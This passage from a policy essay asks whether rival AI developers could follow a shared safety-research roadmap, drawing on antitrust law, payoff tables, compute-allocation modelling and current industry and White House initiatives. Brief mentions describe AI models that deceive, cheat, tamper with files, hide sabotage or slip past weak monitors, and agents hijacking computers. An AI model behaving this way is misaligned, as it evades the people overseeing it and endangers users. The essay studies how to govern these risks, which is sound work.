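Schnabel and Crane see little use for the 1993 act in AI, because the work moves too fast for formal contracts. If a researcher at one company discovers a trick that defeats every company's weapons filter, the other companies need to know before their lawyers could draft a joint venture agreement. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department would respond to a proposed plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but both often take months.

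This objection is good for urgent warnings but much weaker for a roadmap, which runs for years and has a fixed membership, a written purpose and scheduled meetings. Its organisers could sign one contract, notify the agencies once, and describe the research broadly enough to cover the meetings they expect to hold. They would have to file again only if the membership changed or the work moved into a new field. Waiting several months for a review letter would be a serious drawback in a field that changes this quickly, but the organisers could start with the least risky work in the meantime. ProMarket argues that the agencies are "not unsympathetic" to cooperation on problems that new technology creates, so they might well answer such a request favourably.

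The contract would make an alignment roadmap more formal than the ITRS. For the act to apply, members would need to promise at least to pay for a small staff, contribute engineers or run common tests. They could do this without promising to meet any target or delay any product.

Written records would help as well. In a discussion reported in PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, a speaker named Satia advised companies to connect each restriction in a collaboration to its purpose and review it regularly, since a restriction that was reasonable at the start can become outdated. Companies that publish a roadmap in regular editions could do this review with each new edition.

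Even a properly notified programme could face a suit for actual damages, and its protection would not cover members' discussions of prices or release plans. Developers would also still need a faster channel for the discovery made on Monday. ProMarket mentions plans for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies would exchange information about security threats, and a roadmap could leave urgent warnings to a body like that.

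## Whether competing developers would follow a voluntary roadmap

Antitrust law can allow developers to plan research together, but it can't make them do the work. The ITRS wasn't binding on its members either. Chipmakers and suppliers planned around its dates because mismatched schedules would have cost them money. AI developers would have a similar reason to follow a roadmap for some kinds of safety research but not for others.

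### A shared date and a shared bill

Suppose a chipmaker and a maker of lithography machines can each prepare for a new generation of chips in 1998 or in 2000. The table gives their profits, the chipmaker's first. The numbers in this table and the next are illustrative.

| | Supplier prepares for 1998 | Supplier prepares for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker prepares for 1998 | 5, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Chipmaker prepares for 2000 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

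If the chipmaker expects the supplier to be ready in 1998, it earns 5 by preparing for 1998 and 1 by waiting. If it expects the supplier to be ready in 2000, it earns 3 by waiting and nothing by preparing for 1998. The supplier is in the same position. This is a coordination problem, and a published date may be enough to solve it, because each company will keep to the date once it believes the other will.

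Suppose two AI developers can each move some computing power from their products to safety research. A developer that does this gives up 4 units of value and makes AI safer by an amount worth 3 units to each of the two developers.

| | Developer B contributes | Developer B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Developer A does not | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to contribute to shared alignment research, and a contribution costs the contributor 4 and gives each developer a benefit worth 3. Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it doesn't contribute. The same is true for B, so both end up with 0 when they could each have had 2. This is a collective-action dilemma, and publishing a plan in which both contribute does not change the payoffs. With five developers the waste is greater, because a contribution that costs 4 would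 produce benefits worth 15 in total, but the contributor would still lose 1.

Chipmakers and their suppliers mostly faced the first kind of problem. A chipmaker that ignored the schedule and built a factory two years early would have found no machines, masks or resists ready for it. While Intel was catching up with the memory makers, it could presumably buy equipment that suppliers had already developed for those companies. Once it had caught up, it could go faster only if its suppliers did too.

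The chip industry also had collective-action problems. Each company would have preferred the others to pay for research on obstacles that could halt progress, so SEMATECH charged its members a fee. Calls for a slower chip cycle failed because nobody could penalize companies that ignored them.

### Which kind of problem safety research is

Common tests resemble the first table. Developers that run the same test in the same way can compare their results, and outside researchers can improve one test instead of five. Developers may argue about which test to use, since each would like one on which its own models do well. But an agreed test should last as long as each developer would rather accept a rival's test than have no common test.

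Shared tools pose both a coordination problem and a free-rider problem. Once somebody has built a good interpretability tool, developers only need to agree on a format that lets it work with all their models. Getting the tool built is harder if companies that did not pay for it can use it too. SEMATECH gave its members early access to new equipment, which was a reason to join. A group of AI developers could do the same with safety tools, but other companies' models would be less safe in the meantime, and an accident with one of those models could hurt the members as well.

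Agreeing on a common form for incident reports is likewise a coordination problem, but a company may lose more than it gains by filling one in honestly.

Delaying a release is close to the situation in the second table. A developer that waits loses sales, possibly to rivals, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. Using computing power for safety work has the same structure, except that the developer also benefits if its own models become more reliable.

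### How much computing power safety might need

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled how one developer might divide its computing power over 18 months, as its AI goes from automating programming to outdoing the best human experts. At the start, 50 percent goes to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger from then on, so earlier work lowers it for longer.

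In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if nothing changes. It falls to 51 percent if the developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially in the early months. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario built from judgments about risk, not as estimates of real probabilities.

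Taking the computing power from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, so a developer could do this without falling behind in research. It would still lose sales, and if it acted alone, its customers could move to a rival. Gan's model leaves this out. It has a single developer and a regulator that limits how the developer may divide its computing power, and it represents competition only by a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The model therefore helps estimate what a contribution might be worth, but it doesn't show whether a developer would make one voluntarily.

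Gan also asks whether taking the computing power from capability research would sacrifice fewer services than taking it from customers. It would if research already uses more than about 64 percent of the computing power, even if customers could use everything that research frees when it ends. At least 73 percent of one frontier developer's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. If other developers are similar, slowing capability research would free computing power for safety with the smallest loss of services, but it is also what a company in a race will be most reluctant to do.

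### The Frontier Model Forum

A roadmap would also need somebody to organise it. A consortium helped run the chip roadmap, which involved engineers from all the leading companies, researchers from universities and government laboratories, and members in five regions of the world.

Competing AI developers already cooperate to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Also in 2023, the Forum and several philanthropic funders set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. SEMATECH spent that much about every three weeks. In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, but they have avoided discussing some subjects because of concern about antitrust law.

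The Forum recommends practices and pays for some research, so its work is closer to planning research than to setting rules. It already has a staff, and most of the American developers are members, which makes it the easiest place to start a roadmap. But its members do not include Chinese companies or xAI, SpaceX's AI division. Only companies are members, though outside researchers can receive its grants.

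### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and thought industry would have to provide most of the money. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

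Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but dropped this after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They hoped to launch the Authority without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that in October the head of the task force was considering whether to let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation. The companies do not appear to have launched the Authority by early December.

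The Authority plans to set rules. 李's Chinese account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists standards for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, qualifications for auditors, and ways to carry out the companies' earlier safety promises. The organisers had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this testing. They were considering Beth Barnes of METR and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, which would let outside researchers give advice but not help draft the rules.

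Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. 李 reports concern that the Authority could become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards. The comparison with brokers is also limited, because brokerage firms generally have to belong to FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, while an AI developer could refuse to join the Authority or leave when a rule became expensive.

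### The White House Accord

The Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 also sets rules, mainly on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

On December 3, company leaders and Trump's AI task force agreed on their first deadlines, which cover four of their goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. There is no penalty for missing a date, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

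According to 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), the companies will also publish a roadmap by the end of the year, covering technical safety controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. If that is right, it will probably list which protections companies should install and when. The ITRS also had dates, but many were for things nobody yet knew how to make.

| Organiser | Companies' technical staff | Permanent staff | Outside researchers | Worldwide membership | Main work |
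|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS | From chipmakers and suppliers | SEMATECH helped run it | Helped write it | Five regions | Planned research |
| Frontier Model Forum | From six American companies | Yes | Can receive grants | No | Recommends practices, funds some research |
| Standards Authority | Three companies are planning it | Planned | Possible advisers | No | Would set rules |
| White House Accord | Leaders of six companies meet officials | Government task force | Auditors check compliance | No | Sets rules |

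None of the three AI bodies plans research as the ITRS did. If the Standards Authority took on the job, engineers would be less willing to tell it that a safety test is weak, because it uses that test to judge their employers. The ITRS avoided this problem by stating that nobody had to meet its targets.

The rules could still help a research roadmap by giving it dates. If the Authority announced that from 2028 developers must test whether a model can hide sabotage, somebody would have to develop a reliable test by then, and researchers would know it would have customers. The Forum could plan the research and leave the Authority to decide when a test is good enough to require. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argues that self-regulation can work, but only if the industry collaborates with the government and others with a stake in it.

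### What the absence of Chinese developers would cost

American chipmakers opened their roadmap to other countries partly because they bought much of their best equipment abroad. American AI developers don't depend on Chinese companies for safety tools, so they could run a roadmap without those companies.

A roadmap without Chinese developers would make common tests and published tools moderately less useful. Chinese developers could use whatever the Americans published, but they would have had no say in it and might prefer their own tests. The Americans would also miss problems that only Chinese researchers had noticed. If a model passed an American test and failed a Chinese one, both sides would be unsure which result to believe.

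Developers have much more to lose from anything that slows development. A developer that agrees to wait has to consider every rival that has not agreed. The 12-month limit in Gan's model represents such a rival. If the American companies believed that Chinese ones were close behind, they might accept a delay of weeks but refuse one long enough to solve a hard alignment problem.

Anthropic argues that the United States should keep Chinese AI companies from catching up, and warns that authoritarian governments would otherwise shape the rules for AI. A company with this view is unlikely to invite Chinese companies to plan research with it. Toda, a peace research institute, objects that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that advanced economies designed without them.

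There are narrower ways to include China. The Singapore Consensus brought together researchers from 11 countries without requiring their employers to share secrets, and a roadmap's organizers could publish its list of unsolved problems in a similar setting. In September the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline needs much less trust than joint research, because each side can decide what to report.

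### Whether a roadmap would speed up the race

A shared schedule could give AI developers dates to beat, as the chipmakers' roadmap may have done. If the schedule gave an expected date for agents that can run research projects alone, a developer that had planned for a later date might spend more to build them sooner.

Publishing estimated dates in a roadmap would probably have little effect, because developers already announce such dates themselves, as OpenAI has for its automated AI researcher. A roadmap's estimate would add information only if it drew on results that the companies had kept private.

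Safety research can also speed up development by removing a reason to wait. Suppose a developer has held back an agent because it sometimes tampers with files. A shared monitoring tool that catches the tampering would let the developer release the agent months earlier. That is a good outcome if the tool works, but if it catches only the clumsy attempts, the developer has released a dangerous agent sooner.

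A roadmap could instead slow development if developers agreed to wait for a safety result before moving to the next capability level. Alaga and Schuett propose such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some research, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. They resume only when they have adequate protections in place.

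A roadmap could supply the tests and describe the protections. But every notice of a failed test would also tell the other developers that somebody had reached a new ability, and a company that ignored the pause would know which ability to pursue. Developers could reduce this risk by telling only an independent body, which would ask the others to pause without explaining why, though the others would find such a request hard to obey for long.

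Slowing down reduces total risk only if safety knowledge grows fast enough in the extra time. Gan separates the risk of each step to a stronger model from the risk of using a model of a given strength for another month. Slower research does not change the risk of each step, but it adds to the risk from use because people spend longer at each dangerous level. A roadmap could help safety knowledge grow by listing useful work before a slowdown starts.

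### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

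Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the problems of stronger ones. Studying those weak models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them for alignment.

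The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this whether or not others follow.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says this needs government support, partly for legal reasons.
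3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and have evaluators confirm it, not to stop training models. The plan consists mainly of rules, so it would need a research roadmap, or something like it, to guide what developers do with the extra time.

The evaluators matter most for the collective-action dilemma. Suppose the two developers in the second table choose again every quarter, and each stops contributing for good once it learns that the other has stopped. Let d be how much a developer values the next quarter's result compared with this quarter's. Contributing forever is worth 2 + 2d + 2d² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − d). A developer that stops gets 3 a quarter until the other finds out, and nothing after that. If finding out takes k quarters, it is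 better to keep contributing when:

dᵏ > 1/3

If the other developer finds out after one quarter, d must be above 0.33, but if it takes a year, d must be above 0.76. Evaluators inside each company could shorten that time, making cooperation easier to sustain. But a developer that expects a few months' lead to decide the whole race will put little value on later quarters, so even quick detection may not be enough.

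A good reputation could also make contributing worthwhile. In the second table, any reward above 1 would make contributing the better choice whatever the other developer did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such a reward in hiring. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence, but AI companies do compete hard for researchers, many of whom care about safety.

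By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed an employees' statement on pacing the frontier, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, so many employees who want a slower pace may be unwilling to press their employers openly.

### Objections to the plan

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's call. Their support is weak evidence that they would slow down, since each could praise the idea without committing to it and wait for the others to act.

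Other people rejected the warning itself. President Trump dismissed talk of AI's dangers as "hoaxes". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said that predictions of AI destroying humanity are irresponsible and have no basis in science. Nvidia sells chips to most of the developers, so it would lose business in a slowdown. Huang is right that Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a guess, but the break-in at Hugging Face did happen, and a developer can reasonably want better safeguards before its agents become more capable.

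Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel". He objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Letting smaller companies help write a research roadmap, as the ITRS did with suppliers, could address part of this objection. Limits on the pace of development are harder to defend against it because they could stop a smaller company from catching up.

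In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader may gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. But Anthropic accepted the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and by doing so it gives up some secrecy and gets no protection from competition.

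In November Amodei conceded that a leading company speeds up the whole field. The sequel still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but it proposes legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law could also make the penalty for refusing to contribute larger than what a developer saves by refusing. In the second table, any penalty above 1 would be enough.
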